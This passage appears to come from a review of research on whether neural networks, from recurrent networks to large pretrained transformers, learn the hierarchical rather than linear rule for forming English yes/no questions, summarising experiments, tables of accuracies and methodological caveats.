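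Each network had an encoder, which read the statement word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers called the encoding, and a decoder, which then wrote the output one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues built both parts from the same kind of recurrent unit, either the simple recurrent network (SRN) that Lewis and Elman had used, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), or the LSTM. GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control what the network keeps in memory. They tested each kind with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder also use the encoder's intermediate states. They trained each of the six resulting architectures 100 times on each of the two languages, from different random starting points, for 1,200 networks in all.

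### First-word and full-sentence accuracy

Full-sentence accuracy, the strictest score, is the share of outputs that match the correct sentence word for word. McCoy and colleagues argued that it was too strict for the withheld questions, because a network can drop or repeat a word for reasons unrelated to the choice of rule. They instead used first-word accuracy, the share of questions that begin with the correct auxiliary. They scored only statements whose two auxiliaries differed. In the language with agreement, they also required both auxiliaries to agree with the subject, so that a network could not find the right one by agreement alone.

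The full-sentence scores in the table are averages over 100 networks trained on the language with agreement. "Familiar types" are new sentences from the five combinations included in training.

| Architecture | Familiar types, full sentence | Withheld type, full sentence | Withheld type, first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 0.1% | 0.0% | Little preference |
| SRN with attention | 94.2% | 1.0% | Little preference |
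| GRU | 98.3% | 0.8% | First auxiliary nearly always |
| GRU with attention | 97.5% | 3.3% | Usually the main auxiliary |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 4.6% | First auxiliary in most runs |
| LSTM with attention | 99.8% | 13.3% | First auxiliary in most runs |

Five of the six architectures learned the familiar types almost perfectly. The exception was the SRN without attention, which mostly erred by replacing words with others of the same part of speech. Its score rose to 81% when McCoy and colleagues counted these replacements as correct. On the withheld type, the best architecture depends on the measure. Only the GRU with attention had a strong preference for the main auxiliary, but the LSTM with attention produced four times as many completely correct questions.

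A fully correct question must begin with the correct word, so the LSTM's 13.3% full-question accuracy must come from the minority of cases in which its first word was right. One of the 100 LSTMs with attention had near-perfect first-word accuracy. Statements with the same auxiliary in both clauses may also have raised the average, because the first word is unlikely to be wrong for these statements. The average thus combines many networks that followed the linear rule with a few that did not.

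Wrong word choice explains less of the GRU's low score. Counting replacements within the same part of speech as correct raised the score only from 3.3% to 4.1%, so most of its mistakes must have been of another kind.

All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement than in the one without. Agreement could not be used to identify the correct auxiliary in the test sentences, so the networks must have learned something more general from it. Even so, first-word accuracy often varied considerably among networks of the same architecture, depending on their initial weights.

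### Moving one auxiliary and deleting another

To turn "his newt who can giggle could swim" into a question, a network has to put *could* at the front and delete it from its old position. McCoy and colleagues classified the questions that the GRU with attention produced by which auxiliary it put at the front and which one, if any, it deleted. They could classify 65% of the outputs this way.

| | First auxiliary at the front | Second auxiliary at the front | Another auxiliary at the front |
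|---|---|---|---|
| First auxiliary deleted | 7% | 24% | 4% |
| Second auxiliary deleted | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Neither deleted | 4% | 21% | 2% |

The second auxiliary is the main one, so the correct question, "could his newt who can giggle swim", belongs to the 3% in the middle of the table. The linear rule would produce "\*can his newt who giggle could swim", which accounts for 7%. In the two largest groups, the network put the right auxiliary at the front and then went wrong:

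- In 21% of the outputs it deleted nothing, as in "\*could his newt who can giggle could swim". Children often make this mistake.
- In 24% it deleted the first auxiliary, as in "\*could his newt who giggle could swim". Crain and Nakayama never observed this mistake in children, and McCoy and colleagues consider it incompatible with the hierarchical rule.

The row and column totals show that the networks put the second auxiliary at the front in 48% of the outputs and the first in 11%, but deleted the first in 35% and the second in only 3%. They seem to have followed the hierarchical rule in choosing the first word and something like the linear rule in choosing what to leave out. Both choices fit the training questions, in which the auxiliary to move and delete was always the first one in the string. First-word accuracy measures only the choice of which auxiliary to put at the front, the step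 that the GRU got right. Crain and Nakayama's 60% is a score for whole questions, so it is more naturally compared with full-sentence accuracy.

Children probably do not form questions by editing statements. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that children more plausibly start from a meaning that the statement and the question share. Fitz and Chang (2017) trained a network to produce questions from a structured representation of the message, without any examples of complex questions in its training. As it learned, it made errors such as auxiliary doubling at rates similar to children's. They argue that the structure of messages supports structure dependence in grammar. Their network shows that a learner that starts from meaning can form these questions, but a network that reads only strings of words does not have structured messages to learn from.

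### What the encodings contained

A network that moves the wrong auxiliary may not encode which one belongs to the main clause, or it may encode this and still have learned the wrong rule. McCoy and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by training simple classifiers on the encodings. One classifier had to identify the main auxiliary of the statement. Another had to identify the fourth word, which had no fixed grammatical role. A third had to identify the subject's head noun, which was always the second word.

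A classifier could easily identify the main auxiliary from the encodings of the GRU without attention and both kinds of LSTM, although most of these networks moved the first auxiliary. For the SRN with attention, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the GRUs and LSTMs had the information they needed but learned the task as moving the first auxiliary. This suggests that a network can score low on the transformation test even when its encodings contain information about structure.

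The networks also had to copy statements, so those without attention needed to keep every auxiliary in the encoding. The classifier shows that a simple calculation could identify the main auxiliary from the encoding, but not that the decoder used this information.

Classifiers could recover the main auxiliary from the encodings of the GRU with attention but, unlike for the other networks, did poorly on the fourth word and the subject noun. The decoder could still get the other words through attention. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this network generalized better because it ignored information about word order, not because it encoded more about structure.

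### Parse trees and a second transformation

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 networks to find out which features of a network favor the hierarchical rule. Small technical choices made large differences. GRUs had a median first-word accuracy of 78% with attention that selects positions in the input without using their content, and 17% with attention that uses the content. SRNs showed the reverse, with 43% when attention ignored content and 64% when it used it. Individual SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%.

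Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs came from the range of numbers in their memory. A GRU keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no limit, which makes counting easier. A network that can count words can keep track of their positions, so it may learn the linear rule more easily. When McCoy and colleagues imposed the limit on LSTMs, first-word accuracy rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed it from GRUs, accuracy fell from 78% to 54%.

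They then built networks that follow a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. The encoder repeatedly combines the numbers representing two neighboring words or phrases into numbers representing the larger phrase, until it reaches the whole sentence. The decoder works in the opposite direction, from the whole sentence down to single words. The researchers supplied the correct trees.

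| Encoder | Decoder | Familiar types, full sentence | Withheld type, first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | Word by word | 88% | 3% |
| Word by word | Tree | 0% | 90% |
| Tree | Word by word | 96% | 13% |
| Tree | Tree | 96% | 99% |

The network with a tree in both parts also got 69% of the withheld questions entirely right, while all the other networks in the study scored close to 0%. But it had considerable help from the tree of the correct question, which has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none before the main verb. This largely determines which auxiliary to leave out.

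In further experiments, networks that followed incorrect trees, which always branched to the right, had a first-word accuracy of 5%. A word-by-word GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text reached 35%. Tree networks trained on questions formed by the linear rule learned that rule perfectly. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the trees gave the network a preference for the hierarchical rule that contrary examples could override.

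A network might choose the main auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, such as the frequencies of certain word sequences. To check this, researchers added a second transformation, turning past-tense sentences into the present tense. "My yak swam" becomes "my yak swims", so the network must choose between a singular and a plural verb. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with *zebra*, giving *swims*, while a rule based on word order makes it agree with the most recent noun, *yaks*, giving *swim*. As with questions, the training examples fitted both rules.

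The GRUs and SRNs that had preferred the main auxiliary in questions now almost always made the verb agree with the most recent noun. No word-by-word architecture that had learned the familiar sentences got more than 5% of the verbs right in sentences that distinguish the rules, while the tree network got 94%. The earlier successes therefore did not come from a general preference for structure, though testing only questions could easily have suggested that they did.

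Children learn many constructions at once, and evidence about one might help them with another. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training a GRU on both transformations, with data that unambiguously supported the hierarchical rule for only one of them. Accuracy on the other stayed low, at 9% for questions and 17% for verbs. Verb accuracy rose to 99% when all sentences contained auxiliaries, but the researchers think this was only because the question data included statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which showed the correct agreement.

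They took their results to suggest that a preference for hierarchical rules requires explicit reference to structure, at least in a learner that has only text. Children may get this structure from other sources, such as meaning or the rhythm of speech.

### Transformers and long training

Transformers seemed at first to fit this conclusion. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank titled their 2021 paper *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. Summarizing such work in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) writes that transformers tend to choose linear rules or rules based on counting.

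Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute the failure to how long the models trained. Petty and Frank stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentence types stopped improving. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, long past that point. Average first-word accuracy on the withheld questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to just under 90% by the end of training. On the present-tense task, accuracy rose from below 50% to just under 80%. The effect resembles grokking, the name other researchers had given to a pattern they found on small arithmetic-like tasks, in which a network generalizes long after it has mastered its training examples.

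The number of layers also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten runs at each depth, and counted how many runs exceeded 80% accuracy on the withheld sentence type at some point in training. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did when the model was very shallow or very deep. Petty and Frank had used only one to three layers.

To explain which models succeeded, Murty and colleagues measured how closely each model's internal computation could be approximated by combining words along a tree. The score was highest at the network depth that generalized best. All the models developed computations whose closest trees resembled the correct parse. As with the recurrent networks' encodings, a model could develop roughly the right structure and still form the wrong questions.

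The result shows that ordinary transformers can generalize hierarchically from such data. It is weaker evidence that they will, because accuracy on familiar sentences doesn't indicate when they will start to, and a run that exceeds 80% may later fall back. The score on questions counts only the first word, so it doesn't show whether the models wrote whole questions correctly. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) links the preference for hierarchical generalization to the language modeling objective, which trains the model to predict every word of both the statement and the question.

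### Copied statements and opposite outcomes

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn some statements into questions and copy others. They found that the copied statements determine which rule a model learns for forming questions. They trained 50 models on each training set, keeping the questions the same and changing only the statements to copy.

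- With no copied statements, none of the models learned the hierarchical rule.
- With copied statements that had no relative clause on the subject, none of them learned it either.
- When all the copied statements had a relative clause on the subject, the models strongly favored the hierarchical rule.

All of these models made no errors on the familiar types. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model needs to predict the next word. If nothing comes between a subject and its verb, the model can rely on neighboring words. A relative clause on the subject separates the two and adds its own verb, so the model has to keep track of two subjects and two verbs, which it can do more efficiently with a tree.

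In the withheld-case design, the networks therefore see no questions that separate the rules, but they do see many statements that the rules would turn into different questions. These statements made up about a quarter of McCoy and colleagues' original training set, whereas the mothers in Kam and colleagues' corpus hardly used relative clauses. Older children hear more complex speech, but the gap between the two datasets still makes it risky to draw conclusions about children from these networks.

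The same change improved results on the present-tense task. When only 5% of the training sentences had a relative clause on the subject, most models scored below chance on sentences like the one about the zebra and the yaks. As the share rose towards 50%, most learned to make the verb agree with the subject.

Even with suitable data, some runs failed. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and found that accuracy on the withheld questions could swing widely during training, while accuracy on familiar types remained stable. They measured this with total variation, the average change between one test and the next:

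TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests. Suppose a model scores 20%, 80%, 30% and 90% in four successive tests. Its accuracy changes by 60, 50 and 60 points, about 57 on average. A model that climbs steadily through 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% starts and ends at the same scores, but its accuracy changes by only about 23 points on average.

The runs with stable accuracy all ended at either 100% or 0%, because they had settled on one of the two rules and applied it everywhere. The unstable runs ended in between. The mix of copied statements changed how often each outcome occurred. When most of the evidence was hierarchical and a 10% share of statements favored the linear rule, stable runs ended at both extremes, despite having the same data and architecture.

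Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, confirmed the pattern with 80 runs per setting. When 10% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but individual runs ended either at 0% or at 80% to 100%. Some runs ended at 0% even when all the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule. With 90% favorable statements, models with three layers clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers reached 100%, and the rest were at or near 0%.

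Identical models trained on identical data can learn opposite rules, so an average over training runs may not describe any single run. If 40 of 50 runs score 100% and the other ten score 0%, the average is 80%. A study with only a handful of runs could easily miss one of the two outcomes. The split also complicates claims about which rule an architecture prefers.

### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, looked for an architecture that would learn the hierarchical rule without parse trees or very long training. They added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. While reading "my walrus that will eat can giggle", a program can put the unfinished main clause on the stack, process *that will eat*, and then return to the main clause.

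A network is hard to train when each stack operation either happens or does not, so DuSell and Cotterell used stacks that allow several operations at once with different weights. The simpler version, a superposition stack, blends the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. The nondeterministic version follows all possible sequences of operations, so it can consider several analyses of a sentence at once.

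They replaced the attention mechanism in one or two of a transformer's five layers with a stack and trained each model five times, stopping when it no longer improved on familiar sentence types. Their scores also differ from earlier ones because they averaged the probability that the model gave to the output each rule predicts, instead of taking its most likely output. The table shows the results on withheld English questions.

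| Transformer | Full question, hierarchical | Full question, linear | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% | 13.5% |

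The transformer without a stack favored the hierarchical rule when scored on the question's first word, but the linear rule when scored on the whole question. As the first word, it gave the main auxiliary almost twice the probability of the statement's first auxiliary. Yet it gave the linear rule's complete question more than twenty times the probability of the correct one. Nearly 90% of the probability went to questions that matched neither rule.

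With a single nondeterministic stack, both measures favored the hierarchical rule. The network scored 32% on full questions, which DuSell and Cotterell contrast with a typical 0% in earlier work. McCoy and colleagues' tree network scored 69%, but it was given the parse trees. The 32% is uncertain because the five runs had a standard deviation of 19 points.

Scores based on probability tend to fall as outputs get longer. If a model gives each of ten words a probability of 95%, it gives the full sentence about 60%, although its most likely output would be right every time. DuSell and Cotterell's full-sentence scores are so not directly comparable with those of McCoy and colleagues. The first-word scores are less affected. For the transformers trained for a long time, DuSell and Cotterell list first-word accuracies of roughly 92% for Murty and colleagues, 84% for Qin and colleagues and 75% for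 Ahuja and colleagues, but they list no full-sentence scores for these models on the withheld questions.

The stacks helped more with some transformations than with others. On the present-tense task, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack came closest to the hierarchical rule, but still gave slightly more probability to agreement with the most recent noun (52% against 48%). On German questions such as "kann dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, feiern?" (can your raven who has eaten celebrate?), the same model put the right verb first every time, but gave the complete correct question an average probability of 0.4%.

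## Judgment and transformation tests applied to the same grammar

Most transformation experiments used artificial grammars, while most judgment tests used models trained on ordinary text, so a difference in scores between the two could come from the training data rather than the test. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, gave both tests to the same kinds of network, trained on the same speech.

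They used the North American English part of CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with children, and left out the children's own speech. The training set had about 8.5 million words, a little below the estimated 10 to 33 million that an American child hears by age three. They trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers to predict the next word. Both kinds predicted unseen speech better than a 5-gram model, so they had learned more than the frequencies of short word sequences.

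The networks also did well on Zorro. On each phenomenon, most runs scored above 90%, though at least one scored near 50%. But simple rules about word position solve much of Zorro, and it has no yes/no questions, so Yedetore and colleagues wrote their own test of them.

### A choice among six questions

Each test item starts from a statement with one auxiliary in a relative clause modifying the subject and another before the main verb, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". To make a question, Yedetore and colleagues put either the first or the main auxiliary at the front, then deleted the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from its original position. This gives six candidates, only one of them grammatical. The networks did not see the statement. The table shows how often each type of candidate had the highest probability per word.

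| Candidate | Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \*Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | First | First | 1% | 1% |
| \*Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | First | Main | 39% | 31% |
| \*Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | First | Neither | 20% | 25% |
| \*Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | Main | First | 14% | 16% |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | Main | Main | 12% | 6% |
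| \*Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | Main | Neither | 14% | 21% |

The two auxiliaries always required different verb forms (*has seen*, *did try*). Otherwise, the same candidate question could be wrong for one statement and right for another. For example, "Did the boy who did see the person laugh?" is the correct question for "The boy who did see the person did laugh", but a learner could also produce it from "The boy who did see the person can laugh" by copying the first auxiliary to the front and deleting the main-clause auxiliary.

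The correct question was the second-rarest choice for both kinds of network. Yedetore and colleagues also count the last type in the table as fully hierarchical, because it fronts the main auxiliary and errs only in not deleting the original. Together, the two types make up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers'.

The networks chose the question that the linear rule produces 1% of the time, less often than any other type, so they had not simply learned that rule. The LSTMs chose one of the four more popular types 87% of the time, and the transformers did so 93% of the time. In all four, the fronted auxiliary appears again later in the question. A tendency to repeat a recent word would produce this pattern without any rule about clauses.

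Yedetore and colleagues suggest two reasons why networks that did well on Zorro did so badly here. Yes/no questions may be harder to learn than Zorro's phenomena, or a choice among six may be stricter than a choice between two. Suppose a model prefers the correct question to any single rival 90% of the time. If its errors on the five rivals were independent, it would rank the correct question first in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the groups. But strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because a random choice among six is right 17% of the time and both kinds of network did worse than that. Something about the wrong candidates must have led the networks to prefer them. A test with only the two rules' questions would probably have hidden this, since the networks chose the correct question far more often than the linear one.

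### The same networks producing questions

The hierarchical rule relates a question to a statement, but the six-way test uses only questions. For the transformation test, Yedetore and colleagues collected the yes/no questions in a parsed part of CHILDES, worked out the statement behind each, and put the statement before its question, as in "you can spell your name . can you spell your name ?" One group of networks learned only from 10,870 such pairs, while another learned to predict words in the whole corpus before learning from the pairs.

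Nearly all the questions that children hear fit both rules, so this training is close to a design that deliberately withholds the cases where the rules differ. On new pairs from the same source, the transformers trained only on pairs got 87% of full questions right, and the LSTMs got 68%. With the extra training, the transformers got 93% right and the LSTMs 66%. The models almost always got the first word right.

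Yedetore and colleagues then generated two sets of 10,000 statements. In one set, with statements such as "a girl was playing", both rules front the same auxiliary. In the other, with statements such as "a boy who is playing can try", they front different auxiliaries. The networks seldom produced a whole question correctly in either set, so their failures on whole questions reveal little about which rule they had learned. The first word of each question is more informative. Where the rules disagree, the first words from both kinds of network followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training the networks on the whole corpus beforehand made the LSTMs modestly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

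The result also depended on which auxiliaries were in the statement. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the transformers usually began the question with a word that was neither of the two. For other pairs they usually chose whichever came first, and for others they usually chose the same auxiliary wherever it stood. This last pattern can make the average misleading. For example, a model that always fronts *can* follows the linear rule on "The girls who can swim do sing" and the hierarchical rule on "The girls who do swim can sing". It would score 50% on such a set, the same as a model that uses each rule half the time, although it has learned neither rule.

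Both tests indicate that these networks had not learned the hierarchical rule. In the judgment test, the networks rarely preferred the full question that the linear rule produces, but in the transformation test they often began their own questions as that rule would. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learners of this kind need a stronger preference for structure, or information beyond the words, such as meaning or intonation. Their evidence covers only two architectures and one fairly small corpus, and they acknowledge that another learner without a built-in preference might succeed.

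### Pretrained models that classify sentences

Models trained on much more text do better on the same rule. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, trained classifiers on top of BERT to label single sentences as acceptable or not. They withheld some cases from training and repeated the training 20 times.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
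|---|---|---|
| Training | Has the man who is going seen the cat? | \*Is the man who going has seen the cat? |
| Test | Has the man seen the cat who is going? | \*Is the man has seen the cat who going? |

This reverses McCoy and colleagues' design. The training sentences have a relative clause on the subject, the type those researchers withheld, so BERT's training data included direct evidence against fronting the first auxiliary. The surface rule that still fits the training data, fronting the *last* auxiliary, gives the wrong answer on the test sentences, where the relative clause comes at the end.

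Warstadt and Bowman counted a test pair as correct only if the classifier labeled both sentences correctly, which a random classifier would do 25% of the time. All 20 classifiers scored above 99%. They had not learned to front the last auxiliary, but they may not have needed the hierarchical rule either. Both unacceptable sentences in the table contain *who going*, and neither acceptable one does. A classifier that rejected only sentences with *who* directly before a verb form like *going* would label all four correctly. Kam and colleagues found that the bigram model's success depended on this kind of cue.

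BERT may also have known from its earlier training which questions are good English. To test whether it prefers structural rules when learning something new, Warstadt and Bowman gave it an arbitrary task, detecting whether the verb in a relative clause is in the past tense. In training, that verb was always the first in the sentence, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady", and in the test it was the last. BERT again generalized by structure. It usually did so for reflexives too, with a median accuracy above 92%, though some classifiers got only about half the pairs right.

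The exception was *any*, which normally needs a negation in the right structural position. "Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs" is fine, but "\*Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" is not, because the negation is inside the relative clause. BERT generalized by word order here, so it had not acquired a general preference for structure.

### Pretrained models that produce sentences

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, argue that success at classification may overstate a model's syntactic competence, because models can make many of the choices correctly using cues from neighboring words. They instead had pretrained models turn sentences into questions and passives. The models were T5 and BART, which generate one text from another, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. Each was trained on 100,000 examples per task, and about half of these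 only required copying the sentence. The training transformations were consistent with both rules.

The surface rule for passives is to move the second noun phrase to the front. It turns "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses" instead of "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". The wrong answer is grammatical, so only comparison with the original shows the mistake.

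The table gives the share of held-out items on which the model moved the right auxiliary or noun to the front. For the pretrained models, the shares are averages over training.

| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | | 100% | |
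| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | | 100% | |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The models without pretraining got almost no full sentences right. T5 and mT5 got nearly 100% right except in German passives, and the BART models did worse. Size alone does not explain the gap, because when Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, no model exceeded 50% on the first measure, even after 500 passes through the data.

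In most of the remaining errors, the models chose the right word to move but made another mistake. In questions, they often put the main auxiliary at the front but also left it in its original position, as children do. In passives, they dropped a phrase, turning "My yaks below the unicorns comforted the orangutans" into "The orangutans were comforted by my yaks". When mT5 learned only English questions and then had to form German ones, it almost always fronted the right auxiliary but almost never deleted the original.

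The models might have met the answer in their pretraining text. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million sentences from mT5's English text for a statement next to its own question, with at least two auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. The chance of finding a pair is thus about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per sentence, and about 0.45% of sentences have a relative clause on the subject and an auxiliary. If the two are independent, the roughly 3.78 billion English sentences in the corpus would contain

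3.78 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 4.5 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2

pairs that distinguish the rules. The estimate says nothing about how many such questions appear without their statement, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the models had probably seen questions of that structure. Memorizing matched pairs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but familiarity with the right kind of question is not.

In both judgment and transformation tests of English questions, pretrained models mostly follow structure, and models trained on little text mostly do not. The comparison is loose for the pretrained models because Warstadt and Bowman used a different model and withheld a different type of sentence. Only Yedetore and colleagues used the same kinds of network and the same training text in both formats.

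### Five training objectives

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* includes a test that falls between judgment and transformation. A sequence classification model reads a statement and chooses the first word of the corresponding question from four auxiliaries. As in a transformation test, the model must relate a question to a statement, but it generates no text. The study compares this training objective with four others, using transformers trained from scratch. The table shows first-word accuracy on the withheld English questions.

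| Objective | What the model learns to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Predict every word of the statement and the question | 76% on average, with some runs at 100% |
| Prefix language modeling | Predict only the words of the question | 60% at best, with three of five runs at 100% |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Read the statement with an encoder and write the question with a decoder | Below 60%, with no run at 100% |
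| Sequence classification | Choose the question's first auxiliary | Below 60%, with no run at 100% |
| Cloze completion | Fill in hidden auxiliaries in the question | Below 60%, with no run at 100% |

The low classification score shows that choosing from a short list is not always easy. But the comparison with language modeling is not quite fair. A classifier cannot copy sentences, so it was trained without the copied statements, which were the only place where the other models saw a relative clause on the subject. The language model's accuracy also fell sharply without these statements, so the classifier's failure may come from the missing sentences as much as from its objective.

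The language models were right almost every time on German questions and passives, while models trained on classification again failed to learn the hierarchical rule. On the present-tense task, the language models reached about 75% and the sequence-to-sequence models came close. Ahuja and colleagues doubt that the sequence-to-sequence models had learned the rule, because the subject is always the first noun in the test sentences and a model can score well by making the verb agree with that noun. A simple classifier could recover each word's grammatical category from the language model's internal states 99% of the time, compared with 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model.

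The study also uses a judgment test for the same agreement rule. Given "my zebra by the yaks", the model must assign a higher probability to *swims* than to *swim*. Language models trained on 120 types of sentence got nearly all of these right, compared with about 75% when they had to rewrite a past-tense sentence. The gap looks like an effect of format, but the two sets of training sentences also differed, and the choice of sentences can greatly affect accuracy. With only 12 types of sentence in training, accuracy on the judgment test fell to about 50%.

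A model with a low score can also contain a smaller network that solves the task. Ahuja and colleagues took a model that fronted the right auxiliary only 30% of the time and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that pass information between words. Switching off one set of heads gave 100% accuracy on the withheld questions, and switching off another gave 0%. They used 100 withheld questions to find the successful set, so the result does not show that the model would have learned this solution by itself. They found no comparable set in networks with random weights.

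### Pairs that small models fail

A judgment test can also expose failure, as PoSH-Bench does for question formation. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,500 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair formed by the hierarchical rule and the other by the linear rule, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "\*Did the man who the boy see will leave?" They trained GPT-2 models on speech and simple texts like those children encounter, and one version of this training data had no sentences that directly support the hierarchical rule. The table shows the percentage of pairs that these models got right, where chance is 50%.

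| Training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-oriented, direct evidence removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | |
| Child-oriented, direct evidence included | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Wikipedia | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

More text did not help, although the models' accuracy on island constraints rose from 68% to 82% over the same range. Direct evidence made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues' scores show that Wikipedia taught question formation better than child-oriented text did, though they write the opposite. At 10 million words, a 5-gram model trained without the direct evidence scored 60.7%, compared with 55.7% for the GPT-2 model. The GPT-2 models also had an advantage over children, because models in such studies usually go through their text several times, as Bazin and colleagues point out.

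These near-chance scores seem to conflict with the six-way test, where the networks hardly ever chose the linear rule's question. The test items may explain the difference. In Yedetore and colleagues' example, deleting the first auxiliary leaves *who seen*, which a model can reject from the neighboring words alone. In one of Yang and colleagues' pairs, it leaves *who read*, which is ordinary English, while the correct question contains the rarer *who did read*, so the neighboring words favor the wrong question.

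Language models can get most of the pairs right. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, got 78.7% of them right. GPT-5.4, when prompted to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, got between 96.8% and 99.8% right on each of the three types of question.

### Results on English yes/no questions

The studies scored different things, so the percentages in this table are not directly comparable.

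| Study | Model | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yedetore and colleagues | LSTM and transformer, 8.5 million words of speech to children | Choice among six questions | Correct question chosen 12% (LSTM) and 6% (transformer) of the time; chance is 17% |
| Yedetore and colleagues | The same kinds of network, trained on statement–question pairs | Producing the question | 68% and 87% of ordinary full questions right; linear rule more common where the rules disagree |
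| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2, 10 to 100 million words of child-oriented text | Choice between two questions | 52% to 56%; chance is 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Original GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | Choice between two questions | 79% |
| Warstadt and Bowman | Pretrained BERT with a classifier | Labeling single sentences | Over 99% of pairs in all 20 runs; chance is 25% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Pretrained T5, mT5, BART and mBART | Producing the question | Right first word in 87%, 99%, 96% and 59% |
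| *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* | Transformer without pretraining, language modeling | Producing the question | Right first word in 76% |
| *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* | Transformer without pretraining, classification | Choice among four auxiliaries | Below 60%, with no run at 100% |

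## Sentence transformation by large pretrained models

T5 and BART were trained on 100,000 examples per task before they were tested. Larger language models can learn a task from an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. The examples can still fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, so the withheld-case design works here too. But the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of English, which probably included questions that distinguish the two rules.

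### Eight examples that fit both rules

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tried the design on ten models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2. Each prompt contained up to eight worked examples, followed by a new statement. The test had 100 statements like the worked examples and 100 for which the linear rule gives the wrong question, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question begins with *haven't*, but the linear rule's begins with *have*. Only the first word of each answer was scored. In a second task, the models had to put past-tense sentences into the present tense. Without worked examples, the models usually dropped the auxiliaries or gave answers like "True" or "No".

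All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on the familiar statements, but they differed widely on the others. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, clearly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was code-davinci-002, whose pretraining text was about one fifth program code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code helps because it is full of nested structures. But the comparison is not controlled. The shares of code are estimates, and the version of CodeLlama they tested had also been trained on instructions, while their version of Llama 2 had not.

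Some prompts also spelled out the structure of each example, either in words or as Python code with variables for parts such as the main subject. In question formation, this tended to raise scores on the familiar statements but not on those where the rules disagreed. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 did best, with about 97% each on the code prompt. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the variable names with invented words like *wug* and *dax*, GPT-4 still scored 96%, but code-davinci-002 fell to 76%, evidently because it had relied on the grammatical terms in the names.

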